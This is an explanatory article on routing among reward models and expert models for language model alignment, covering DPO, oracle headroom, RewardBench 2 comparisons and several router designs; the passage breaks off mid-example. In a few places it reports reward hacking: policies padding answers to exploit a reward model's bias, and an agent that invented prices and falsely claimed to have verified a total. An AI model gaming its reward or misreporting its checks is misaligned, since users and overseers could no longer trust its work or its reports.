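# Routing among reward models and expert models in language model alignment

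## What a router among reward models does

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, first on large amounts of text and then on judgements about which of its responses are good. Human judgement is too slow and expensive to cover every response in the second stage, so developers use a reward model instead, which scores a response to a prompt or indicates which of two responses is better. Training shifts the language model (the policy) towards responses that the reward model scores highly. In routing among reward models, a function called the router picks one reward model from a pool for each input.

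Suppose the policy writes two responses to each of two prompts, one asking for the sum of the first hundred odd numbers and the other for a short poem about winter. The pool holds a maths model trained on marked exercises and a literary model trained on readers' choices between stories and poems. For the sum, one response reaches 10,000 in three terse lines and the other reaches 9,900 in a page of confident prose. The maths model correctly scores the terse response higher, while the literary model is swayed by style and prefers the wrong answer. The poems have no answer to check, so the maths model's scores are close to noise, but the literary model agrees with most readers. A router that sends the sum to the maths model and the poem to the literary model gets both labels right and needs to run only one reward model per prompt.

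*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) motivates routing with much the same contrast between judging a story, where creativity matters, and judging a maths solution, where correctness matters. The invented case is easier than practice, though, because its prompts make it obvious which model to use. Real reward models may overlap heavily in what they do well, and a router has to learn from data which ones to rely on for each input.

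### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses and a label that marks one of them as better. The most common way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

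The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With r(A) = 2.0 and r(B) = 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives A an 82% chance of being the preferred response. Training adjusts the reward model to lower its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's choice. In this example, the loss is about 0.20 if the human chose A and 1.70 if B.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 also give 82%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state formally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Training on preference pairs therefore doesn't determine the overall level of the scores on a given prompt. The levels that reward models end up with still carry some information,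 however. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used scores to select the best responses from a collection that spans many prompts. When they subtracted each prompt's average score, the ranking within each prompt stayed the same but the selected responses became less helpful, for six open reward models and two closed judges.

Reward models score responses on different scales. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting the internals of reward models, reports a scale of 4 to 10 units for one widely used model (Skywork) and of 0.02 to 0.10 for another (ArmoRM). A router therefore can't have every model in the pool score a response and choose the highest score, because Skywork's would almost always be the highest. For the same reason, both responses in a pair have to go to the same reward model.

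Some reward models read a prompt and two responses together and output the probability that one response is better than the other, instead of scoring each response separately. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built one model of each kind from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same data. For the scoring version, they replaced the last layer with one that outputs a single number. For the comparing version, they fine-tuned the model to answer A or B, shuffling the order of the responses so that it would not learn to favour a position, and divided the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B. On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled preference pairs, the comparing version was right on 94.7% of the reasoning pairs, compared with 86.4% for the scoring version. The scoring version did slightly better on ordinary chat, with 99.4% against 98.3%.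 Changing the format alone was therefore enough to give the two reward models somewhat different strengths.

A reward model that compares responses in pairs can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which a model that scores each response separately cannot. But it needs more evaluations when there are many responses to rank. Eight responses need only eight scores, but 28 comparisons if every pair is compared. A pool can include both kinds of model if it is only used to label which response in a pair is better.

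### What the judgements are for

The simplest use is best-of-n sampling. The language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the user gets the top one. No weights change, so this works where fine-tuning is not possible. A related method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trains the language model on the top-ranked responses.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores directly. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy to increase its expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the initial model.

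Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which most work on routing among reward models uses, starts from the same objective and avoids the reinforcement learning. The policy that best trades score against drift has a known form. It takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one; β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues turned this relation round and wrote the score of a response as β times the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula that term cancels. What remains is a loss for each preference pair:

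L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the policy, and π₀ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting model. At the start of training, π and π₀ are equal and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1, doubling the probability of y⁺ and halving that of y⁻ lowers the loss to about 0.63.

No reward model appears in this formula. In the original, offline form of DPO, the labels come from a fixed dataset and may have been written by humans. Dong and colleagues note that a finite dataset covers only a small part of the possible responses, and that the policy soon writes text quite unlike the responses in the dataset. Online DPO closes this gap by having the current policy write the responses. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) describes a loop in which the policy samples several responses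 to each prompt in a batch, a reward model forms preference pairs from them, the DPO loss updates the policy, and the updated policy writes the responses for the next batch. Versions differ in how they form the pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes the variant that keeps the best and the worst of the sampled responses, while Nguyen and colleagues draw ten pairs at random for each prompt. In a version by Guo and colleagues, covered in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a suitably prompted general language model picks the better of two responses.

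Online DPO needs a label for every new pair of responses, and a router can choose which reward model supplies it. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the quality of the labeller contributes to online DPO's advantage over offline DPO, which is usually attributed to the policy learning from its own responses. They gave offline and iterative DPO the same starting dataset and the same small policies, of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and iterative DPO still performed better. A reward model fitted to a dataset cannot contain more information about preferences than the dataset does. Their explanation is that a separate reward model uses that information better, since it judged new responses more accurately than the preferences implicit in a DPO-trained policy did. One large synthetic reward model supplied both the original labels and the final evaluation, so the result is limited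 evidence about human preferences.

### Three places where routing happens

Researchers use the word "routing" for three arrangements, which differ in what the router picks and in how much has to run.

| Routing among | What it picks | When | What has to run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate reward models | One reward model from the pool | Whenever responses need a label or a ranking | The router and the chosen reward model |
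| Scoring heads inside one reward model | A weight for each head | Each time the model scores a response | The whole reward model, plus a small gate |
| Language models | One language model to answer the prompt | Before any response exists | The router and the chosen language model; the reward model runs only while the router is learning |

In the opening case, the router picks among separate reward models. Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, trained one small reward model for each of five datasets and a router to pick among them. In online DPO, the router can choose a reward model once per batch of prompts, as in LASeR, or once per preference pair, as in Wu and Lu's method. Choosing per pair lets the router use the two responses as well as the prompt.

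The arrangement inside a single reward model borrows from the mixture of experts, a general neural network design in which a gate assigns weights to several sub-networks, the experts, for each input. The output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs. In the sparse version, only the few experts with the highest weights run, which saves computation. Namgoong and colleagues also built a sparse reward model, with two experts active at a time. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, apply the idea to the final scores. Their reward model, ArmoRM, has 19 scoring heads for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a gate uses the prompt to set their weights. The gate should put weight on safety for a prompt that invites dangerous answers, and on helpfulness for a maths prompt. All the heads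 run every time, but each is only a small addition to one shared network, so the blended score takes little more computation than a single score.

When the pool consists of language models, a reward model can provide the scores used to train the router. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Routing to the Expert*, had six language models answer the same training prompts, scored the answers with a reward model, and trained a small router to predict from the prompt alone which language model would score well. The router then sends each user's prompt to one language model. They wanted this to replace having all six models answer and a reward model rank the results. Raw scores can be compared in this case because a single reward model scores every answer to the same prompt.

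### The reasons for routing

Advocates of routing among reward models argue that different models are better at different tasks. Wu and Lu point to RewardBench 2, a later benchmark of the same kind, on which Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first overall. It beats the runner-up, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, on maths and safety but loses to it on factuality. Nguyen and colleagues add that leaderboards rest on human labels that are sometimes wrong or ambiguous, so a developer who takes the top model may not have the best one for the task. On this argument, a router spares the developer from having to choose one model. But differences between category averages don't show how many more individual pairs would be judged correctly if the best model were chosen for each (the pool's headroom), or whether a router can recognise those pairs from the input.

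Cost is the second consideration. An ensemble runs every reward model and combines their outputs, so a pool of N models needs N calls, while a router needs one. A powerful general-purpose model used as the only judge would be accurate across many domains, but Wu and Lu argue that it would be too expensive to query throughout training. The call counts in the ensemble comparison are right, but they leave out the cost of building and running the router. The comparison also doesn't show that one small general reward model, the cheapest option, would do worse.

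Using different reward models for different inputs also makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one model's flaws. If a single reward model overrates long answers, for example, the policy learns to pad, and its score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, an effect known as reward overoptimisation. Routing helps only if the models have different flaws, because a bias they all share affects the reward whichever one the router picks. The router must also keep using several models, since always picking the same one amounts to training with a single reward model.

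### The main works, 2023 to 2026

This line of work began in November 2023 with Zooter, Lu and colleagues' router among six language models. ArmoRM and its gate followed in June 2024. In July 2024, Namgoong and colleagues published their domain routers and measured accuracy on labelled pairs. LASeR, published in October 2024, chooses the reward model during policy training, using a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from the outcomes of its own choices. In October 2025, Wu and Lu published BayesianRouter, which combines a router trained beforehand on preference pairs with a bandit that keeps learning during policy training.

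In *RLAR* (March 2026), Feng, Wang and colleagues replace the trained router with a language-model agent that picks a reward tool for each query. When no tool fits, the agent fetches another reward model from the internet or writes a checking program. They report 90.4% accuracy on RewardBench 2 for the agent's selection, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 87.4% for an ensemble. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (March 2026) describes a router that chooses among language models instead of reward models. It predicts from the prompt the average reward that each model's responses would earn, and routes by that prediction.

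## Checking whether a pool leaves anything to gain

Routing helps only if the reward models in the pool fail on different inputs and something in the input indicates which are likely to fail. A developer can check both conditions before building a router, using a set of labelled preference pairs and one run of every reward model over them. The results form a grid with a row for each pair and a column for each model, where each cell records whether the model was right or wrong.

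### The oracle router and its headroom

The best single model is the column with the most right answers. The oracle router is an imagined router that always picks a reward model that is right, whenever the pool has one, so its accuracy is the share of rows with at least one right answer. The gap between the two accuracies is the pool's headroom. A real router can then be rated by how much of the headroom it captures:

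captured share = (router − best single) / (oracle − best single)

The share is 1 for the oracle, 0 for a router that only matches the best single model, and negative for a router that does worse than that model.

Take two invented reward models and 200 pairs, half about maths and half about stories.

| | Maths (100 pairs) | Stories (100 pairs) | All 200 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A right | 90 | 66 | 156 (78%) |
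| Model B right | 70 | 80 | 150 (75%) |
| At least one right | 96 | 90 | 186 (93%) |

Model A is the best single model, so the headroom is 93 − 78 = 15 points. A router that sends maths to A and stories to B gets 170 pairs right, or 85%, which captures 7 of the 15 points (47%). To capture the rest, it would have to identify the 6 maths pairs that only B gets right and the 10 story pairs that only A gets right.

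### Why a large oracle gap can mislead

Suppose four judges ignore the responses and each flip a coin. All four are wrong with probability 0.5^4, or 6.25%, so the oracle accuracy is 93.75% and the headroom is almost 44 points. Yet every router's expected accuracy is still 50%, because each judge has an even chance of being right on every input.

The same reasoning works for better judges. If each of N models is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a given model is wrong with probability 1 − p and all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. Hence

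oracle accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each model is independently correct with probability p = 0.8, an oracle that picks a correct model whenever there is one reaches 96% accuracy with two models and 99.84% with four. If p is the same for every input, the best possible router stays at 80% however many models are in the pool. The oracle gap therefore grows with the pool even when the extra models add nothing a router could use.

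Preference pairs make the problem worse because they have only two possible answers. Whenever two models disagree, one of them must be right, so the oracle fails only where every model in the pool picks the wrong response. A model that always prefers the first response and another that always prefers the second have a joint oracle accuracy of 100%.

Most reward models return the same score every time for the same response, so probability here represents what the router can't determine from the input. Let pᵢ(x) be the chance that model i is right on inputs the router can't distinguish from x. The best router picks the model with the largest pᵢ(x), so it gains over the best single model only if the ranking of the models changes with x. To match the oracle, a router would have to pick a correct model for every pair. Running that model would then identify the better response every time, which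 is the judgement that reward models are meant to approximate.

Researchers sometimes read too much into the oracle gap. *Select-then-Solve* (2026), which compares reasoning strategies for language-model agents, finds that an oracle beats the best single strategy by 17.1 points on average. It takes this gap and the low overlap between the strategies' successes as confirmation of "genuine complementarity". The strategies may be complementary, but independent random variation in which problems each one solves also produces a gap and low overlap. A useful control for reward models is to train several copies of one model from different random seeds and compute the oracle gap among the copies. The pool's gap suggests that its models have different strengths only if it is well above the copies' gap.

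### A router that knows only the domain

A more attainable yardstick is a router that sees nothing except the domain of the input and always uses that domain's best model. If domain d makes up a share w(d) of the inputs and model i has accuracy aᵢ(d) there, the yardstick is

domain-only accuracy = Σ w(d) × maxᵢ aᵢ(d)

In the invented example, this is the 85% router. If one model is best in every domain, the domain-only router is no better than that model.

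In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this yardstick to routing among language models. With a pool of twenty small models, the leading routers scored close to the domain-only figure and well below the oracle, and one of them did little more than cluster similar prompts. The researchers suggest that much of routers' gain comes from coarse distinctions such as maths versus code. On 410 of the test queries, at most three of the twenty models could answer correctly. Two of the leading routers picked a correct model for 24.6% and 23.2% of these queries, while a random pick would succeed at most 15% of the time.

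Wu and Lu published per-domain accuracies for four small reward models, which allow the same calculation. Their test set holds 2,939 pairs from RewardBench 2, limited to pairs that at least one of the four models got right, so the oracle scores 100% by construction. The best single model scores 87.65%, which leaves 12.35 points of headroom. Their trained router reached 87.92%. Picking each domain's best model in hindsight would give 89.55%, a gain of 1.9 points over the best single model, or about 15% of the headroom. Nobody knows how much of the other 85% a router could capture.

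Even the 89.55% is slightly inflated, because the winning models for each domain were chosen on the same pairs used to score them. On the 282 pairs about following precise instructions, the winning model is ahead by only seven pairs, which could easily be chance. Choosing the winners on one half of the data and scoring them on the other half removes this bias. A router could also beat this yardstick, since it may find useful distinctions within a domain, such as between algebra and geometry.

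### How much reward models differ by domain

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built the benchmark that most of these comparisons use. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users, in six domains:

- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether a reward model detects errors and made-up claims.
- Precise instruction following (160) adds a checkable constraint, such as a ban on the letter u.
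- Maths (183) runs from school geometry to university calculus.
- Safety (450) tests judgements about when to refuse a request.
- Focus (495) sets an on-topic answer against answers to a subtly altered prompt.
- Ties (102) has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

Outside Ties, the reward model must rank one good response above three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% of ordinary pairs. The Ties score also depends on margins, as a model should separate right from wrong answers more strongly than it separates right answers from each other. Ai2, the institute behind the benchmark, averages the six domain scores for its leaderboard. Malik and colleagues give these scores for three of the top five models:

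| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |

LMUnit's lead over Skywork on factuality, which Wu and Lu cite in favour of routing, is only 2.6 points. The gaps between Skywork and Gemini, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, are much larger. Gemini scores 12.2 points higher than Skywork on maths and 17.9 lower on focus. With every domain weighted equally, a domain-only router over these three models would average 88.1, four points above Skywork alone. Weighting domains by their number of prompts shrinks that gain to about 2.3 points, because maths and Ties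 have few prompts.

Newer results show the same pattern. Among the conventional trained reward models listed in *Skill-RM* (June 2026), Skywork still had the highest score, 84.1. *Support Vector Rubrics* (June 2026) reported that a judge that scores responses against learned written criteria beat a Skywork model on precise instructions, 81.9 to 64.1, but lost on safety, 72.4 to 96.7. The judge's developers attribute the safety result to Skywork's dedicated safety training data.

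Training data can produce such reversals even within one model family. *VERA* (2026) describes further training of a language-model judge on general preference data. The method beat two other ways of training the same models in every domain except safety, where accuracy at the 8-billion-parameter size fell from 81.43% to 50.36%. A developer could keep the earlier version for safety prompts and use the later one elsewhere. In controlled experiments, Malik and colleagues found that Skywork's training data helped most with focus and safety, while the Tulu dataset helped most with factuality. The base model mattered more for maths, where reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama. However, training a single reward model on both datasets gave a better average than training on either alone, so merging the data may be a simpler way to combine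 their strengths than routing.

### Why disagreement is not enough

If two reward models always agree, a router can't gain anything by choosing between them. Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement among the four 7-billion-parameter reward models that their router, LASeR, chooses from. They had Llama-3-8B write pairs of answers to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and compared which answers the reward models preferred. They measured agreement with F1, which combines precision and recall, treating one model's preferences as the correct labels. Complete agreement gives 1, and two models choosing independently at random would score about 0.5.

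Agreement was 0.77 between Qwen and Zephyr, 0.58 between Qwen and Eurus, and 0.43 between Qwen and OLMo. The second figure is barely above chance and the third is below it. Nguyen and colleagues expected this, since Qwen and Zephyr are the strongest of the four on RewardBench's reasoning questions and OLMo is the weakest. That explanation makes the low agreement with OLMo less encouraging for routing, because the disagreements may only reflect OLMo's mistakes.

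A little algebra shows how much disagreement can contribute. Suppose that the better of two models is the only one right on a share u of the pairs, and the weaker model is the only one right on a share v. They disagree on u + v of the pairs, their accuracies differ by u − v, and the oracle gains exactly v over the better model. So

headroom = (disagreement − difference in accuracy) / 2

The maths and story models in the invented example disagree on 33% of pairs and differ by 3 points in accuracy, which gives the 15 points of headroom found earlier. If the better model is right in every disagreement, the headroom is zero, however often the two disagree.

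The formula also shows how Qwen and OLMo could mislead a developer. An F1 of 0.43 means roughly 57% disagreement if the preferences are balanced. If Qwen were right on 70% of these pairs and OLMo on 50% (made-up figures, since agreement alone doesn't reveal accuracy), the headroom would be 18.5 points. But if OLMo were no better than chance on any kind of question, the best policy would still be to use Qwen every time.

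The models' RewardBench scores by category are better evidence for this pool. Qwen is 15 to 20 points ahead of OLMo and Eurus on reasoning but nearly 40 points behind them on chat. A router can exploit a reversal like this because it can usually tell a chat prompt from a reasoning problem.

### Choosing a pool

A developer can start with Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which has item-by-item results for 188 systems on 1,824 items, enough to compute oracle and domain-only accuracies without running any model. Most items are choices among four responses, so four random guessers would have an oracle accuracy of 1 − 0.75^4, or 68%. The final choice should use labelled pairs from the prompts that the policy will train on, because the possible gain depends on the mix of domains.

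A sensible way to build the pool is to start with the best single model, add whichever model most raises domain-only accuracy on held-out pairs, and stop when the gain is too small to matter. The pool may be very small. Choosing the best model for each domain from all 21 in Malik and colleagues' table of top scorers gives an average of 88.2, only 0.1 more than with the three models shown above. Li and colleagues likewise found that a carefully selected subset of language models did better than adding more of them.

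Models built on different base models and training data are better candidates than closely related ones, which are likely to share mistakes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, shares training-data lineage with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The two come from different developers, so a pool can be less varied than its model names suggest.

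There is little direct evidence that variety in a pool improves training. Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt their pool from the best model in each of four RewardBench categories. The policy trained with LASeR on the new pool won 56.28% of comparisons against one trained with the pool's best single model, almost the same as the 56.34% for the original pool. In a separate test, they added up to four weaker models, and accuracy on three reasoning datasets hardly changed.

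Nguyen and colleagues state that LASeR needs at least one reward model whose scores track human judgement on each input. When the domain-only gain is near zero and every model gets the same pairs wrong, a better reward model helps more than a router.

High benchmark accuracy also doesn't guarantee good training results. Malik and colleagues found that average RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-16 selection well across 113 reward models (a correlation of 0.87). But when they used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, the results were similar for benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, and fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models. That drop weighs against the advice to vary the base models. They tested only one starting policy, and online DPO may behave differently, so a developer should try each candidate alone in a short training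 run before adding it to the pool.

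## Training a router before the policy is trained

A developer can also train the router on the grid of right and wrong answers that shows whether a pool is worth routing over. Filling in the grid takes a lot of resources, but simpler routers need only labels that come with the data, such as the type of task or the dataset a prompt came from. A developer can build any of these routers before the policy generates its first response.

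### Fixed rules by task type

The simplest router is a lookup table that sends each type of task to its own grader. It needs no training and no labels except a task tag, which most training data already has because developers assemble it from named datasets. Besides ordinary reward models, the table can include verifiers and rubric graders. A verifier is a program that compares a response with a known answer or runs it against tests. A rubric grader is a language model that checks a response against written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weights combine these marks into one reward. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, so meeting them lowers the reward.

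In *AgentOmnia* (2026), Huawei Cloud's post-training team describes a "reward router" of this kind for training an agent, a language model that completes tasks by calling software tools. The router uses each task's metadata to send the agent's attempt to rule-based checks, a rubric grader or both. The rule-based checks extract the answer, test whether it has the required structure, and compare it with a reference answer by exact or approximate matching. The rubric grader assesses what matching can't settle, using general criteria for all tasks and specific ones for particular tasks. If a check fails to run, a language-model judge grades the attempt instead. The rule-based and rubric verdicts both become a 0 or a 1.

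The team builds its training on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and converts each score r into an advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The formula removes differences in scale between graders, so scores of 4, 6 and 8 from one grader give the same advantages as 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 from another. A fixed rule can therefore use very different graders for different tasks, as long as one grader scores the whole group. Huawei's fallback could break this condition. If a check crashes on a single attempt, the judge grades that attempt while the program grades the rest of the group, and a lenient judge would reward attempts that crash the check.

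The agent's pass rate on the hard part of the team's own benchmark rose from 9.16% to 37.11%. New training tasks, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all contributed to that gain, so it doesn't show how much the router helped. Choosing the right type of grader also doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. When the team audited suspiciously high rewards, it found a procurement plan in which the agent had made up prices for unlisted groceries and falsely claimed to have verified the total.

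A rule can also route individual criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), each criterion in a rubric carries a tag that determines how the system checks it. The checking programs cover values such as times, lists, mathematical expressions and positions in an image. The language model that drafts the rubric can use only the tags allowed for the task. Tasks that involve reading text in images allow the text checker, and tasks that involve locating objects allow the checkers for points and bounding boxes.

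Other laboratories separate tasks less cleanly. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, states that each task domain needs its own reward signals. However, the system it describes blends rule-based functions, reward models that score the outcome, and generative reward models, which write out a judgement. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can express, so the developers use all three to offset the weaknesses of each.

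For deciding what goes in the table, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends starting from the strongest check the task allows. For code, this often means running it. If only an indirect measure is available, the survey advises confirming that the measure tracks success on the real task before relying on it.

Feng and colleagues tested a fixed rule as a baseline for their agent, RLAR. The rule matched numbers for maths, ran unit tests for code and used a Skywork reward model for chat. For translation, it averaged a reward model's score with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. They trained two policies on a mixture of the four tasks and averaged the results over tests of all four:

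| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 29.1 | 37.8 |
| Best of four open reward models used alone | 39.1 | 34.1 |
| Fixed rule | 44.4 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5 as the only judge | 45.9 | 39.9 |
| RLAR | 47.2 | 41.7 |

On Qwen, most of the rule's lead over the open reward models came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Three of those reward models, each used alone, lowered GSM8K accuracy from 32% to zero, while number matching raised it to 95%. The zeros are weak evidence about mathematical ability, because the policies had learned to give every final answer in the format required by another maths dataset, and the reward models had not penalised this.

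The fixed rule left Llama worse than it was before training. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama was already near its ceiling, but both the GPT-5 judge and RLAR improved its average score. They attribute RLAR's lead over the fixed rule in maths and code to extra test cases and stricter format checks, which improve the graders rather than the routing. Routing also mattered, since results fell on almost every test when they replaced RLAR's selector with a random pick from the same tools.

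A lookup table requires someone to know in advance which reward model suits which task. RLAR leaves that decision to a language model, which reads the query, the responses and a description of each reward model. It needs no record of the reward models' past accuracy. RLAR's accuracy depends on which language model makes the choice. On RewardBench 2, it scored 90.4% with GPT-5.1 choosing among the top 50 scoring models on the leaderboard, and 88.2% with GPT-4o. The test had only 400 items, so RLAR's lead over the best single reward model was about 13 items. The method also relies on the descriptions being accurate, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that outdated or deliberately misleading ones could misdirect the language model.

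### Routers trained on domain labels

If prompts arrive without a task tag, a small classifier can learn to predict one. Namgoong and colleagues took this approach in 2024, treating each of five datasets of preference pairs as a domain. Each prompt's label is the name of the dataset it came from, so no one has to label prompts by hand. The training sets held about 141,000 pairs, 57% of them from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. Of the other four datasets, SHP and Oasst contain human-written responses, and Dahoas contains pairs of model-written responses. The last, HellaSwag, is a sentence-completion test that the researchers converted into preference pairs by matching each correct ending with a random wrong one.

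They compared three designs, all built on DeBERTaV3, a family of small language models that turn text into vectors:

- MoRE (Mixture of Reward Experts) is one reward model with a router inside it. It is a sparse mixture of experts, with the gate and the experts placed near the output. The model trains on all five datasets together and doesn't need domain labels.
- RODOS (Router for Domain-Specific Reward Models) has a separate reward model for each dataset and an external router that picks one of them from the prompt. To add a domain, a developer trains one new reward model and retrains the router, leaving the other reward models alone.
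- ARLISS (Adapter Router Lightweight Integrated Rewards Switching) keeps the external router but stores the underlying language model only once. The router and the reward models are adapters, small sets of extra weights that train while the underlying model stays fixed. The system loads the router's adapter to make the choice, then swaps in the adapter of the chosen reward model.

Built on a network of 185 million parameters, RODOS holds six full models (five reward models and a router), or 1,110 million parameters. The six adapters in ARLISS add only about 12 million to the single shared copy. Namgoong and colleagues trained each system with five random seeds and averaged accuracy over the five datasets:

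| Method | Parameters (millions) | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward model, large (the main baseline) | 435 | 0.6972 |
| Single reward model, same network as the routed systems | 185 | 0.6948 |
| MoRE | 207 | 0.6961 |
| RODOS | 1,110 | 0.7003 |
| ARLISS | 197 | 0.6975 |

The averages differ by at most about half a percentage point, and Namgoong and colleagues treat differences below two points as statistically similar. MoRE and ARLISS therefore match the large baseline at less than half its size, but the results don't show that routing improves accuracy. RODOS has the highest average but is two and a half times as large as that baseline. Routing may also contribute little to the saving in size, since the ordinary 185-million-parameter reward model is smaller than every routed system in the table and scores almost the same.

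Every method scored about 0.50 on HellaSwag, no better than guessing, and above 0.99 on Dahoas, so these two datasets are almost no help in comparing the methods. On the remaining three, RODOS averaged 0.669, the large baseline 0.663 and the ordinary 185-million-parameter model 0.658, so all the gaps are still under two points.

The strongest evidence for routing in these data comes from comparing systems built on the same network. Namgoong and colleagues tried three network sizes, and ARLISS beat the ordinary reward model at each one by a small margin, 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. MoRE did not consistently beat the ordinary model, and did slightly worse with the smallest network.

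A domain label records where a prompt came from, but this may not identify the reward model that would judge it correctly. In RODOS it usually does, because each reward model was trained on its own dataset. Even there, training penalises the router for sending an Anthropic prompt to the Oasst model when the Oasst model would have been right. When reward models are downloaded from different developers and each was trained on its own mixture of data, no dataset belongs to any one model, so the router needs labels that record how each model performed.

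### Routers trained on recorded correctness

BayesianRouter gets such labels offline, before policy training begins. Wu and Lu ran all four reward models in their pool on 50,402 preference pairs from HelpSteer3 and RM-Bench, producing over 200,000 judgements. They recorded each right judgement as a 1 and each wrong one as a 0, as in the grid used to measure headroom.

A fifth reward model would have to judge all 50,402 pairs before the router could learn when to use it. If a reward model was trained on some of these pairs, it will look more reliable on them than it is on new text, so the pairs should be ones that no model in the pool has seen.

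The router has to predict these 1s and 0s from the text. A 135-million-parameter language model encodes the prompt together with each response, giving one vector for each response, e and e′. The router combines them into a single description of the pair:

h = MLP([e + e′ ; |e − e′|])

The semicolon means the two vectors are joined end to end, and the MLP is a single trained layer. If e = (0.2, 0.9) and e′ = (0.6, 0.1), the sum is (0.8, 1.0) and the absolute difference is (0.4, 0.8). Swapping the responses changes neither, so their order can't affect which reward model the router picks.

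Because of this symmetry, the sum and the difference reveal the two values in each position of the vectors, but not which value belongs to which response. Suppose one position is 1 for a long response and another is 1 for a response that shows its working. If one pair has a long response with working and a short one without, its vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 0). If another pair has a long response without working and a short one with it, its vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both pairs give a sum of (1, 1) and a difference of (1, 1). If readers prefer to see the working, a reward model biased towards length will tend to be right on the first pair and wrong on the second, but the router can't distinguish the pairs from these two positions alone. Real vectors have hundreds of positions, and training can use one of them for the combination "long and shows its working". The encoder has to learn such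 combinations itself, because the later layer can't recover them.

### Learning from disagreements

The part of the router that makes the choice is a Bradley–Terry head. It gives each reward model n an ability score for the pair, sₙ = h · Eₙ, where Eₙ is a trained vector that represents that reward model. The router picks the highest score. For every preference pair on which model n was right and model m was wrong, the head's loss is

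−log σ(sₙ − sₘ)

This is the formula that trains reward models from human comparisons, with two reward models in place of the two responses.

Training only on the pairs where two models disagree loses no information about which is more accurate. As in the headroom calculation, the gap between their accuracies depends only on the pairs that exactly one of them gets right, so the model that is right on more of the disagreements is more accurate.

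Disagreements make up only part of the record, however, and the encoder could learn from the rest of it. Wu and Lu therefore added a classification head, which predicts separately for each reward model whether it will be right. It has its own trained vector Cₙ for each model and gives a probability of σ(zₙ), where zₙ = h · Cₙ. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened, averaged over every entry in the record. The combined loss is

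L = L(Bradley–Terry) + λ × L(classification)

Wu and Lu set λ to 0.2 and trained the encoder, the combining layer and both heads together in two passes over the data. The classification head is not used to make the final choice, but it improves h during training. Removing it lowered the router's accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points.

### One pair worked through

Take an invented pool of three reward models and two answers to a maths question. The human label favours the shorter answer. Models 1 and 2 agree with the label, while Model 3 prefers the longer answer. A partly trained router might produce these numbers:

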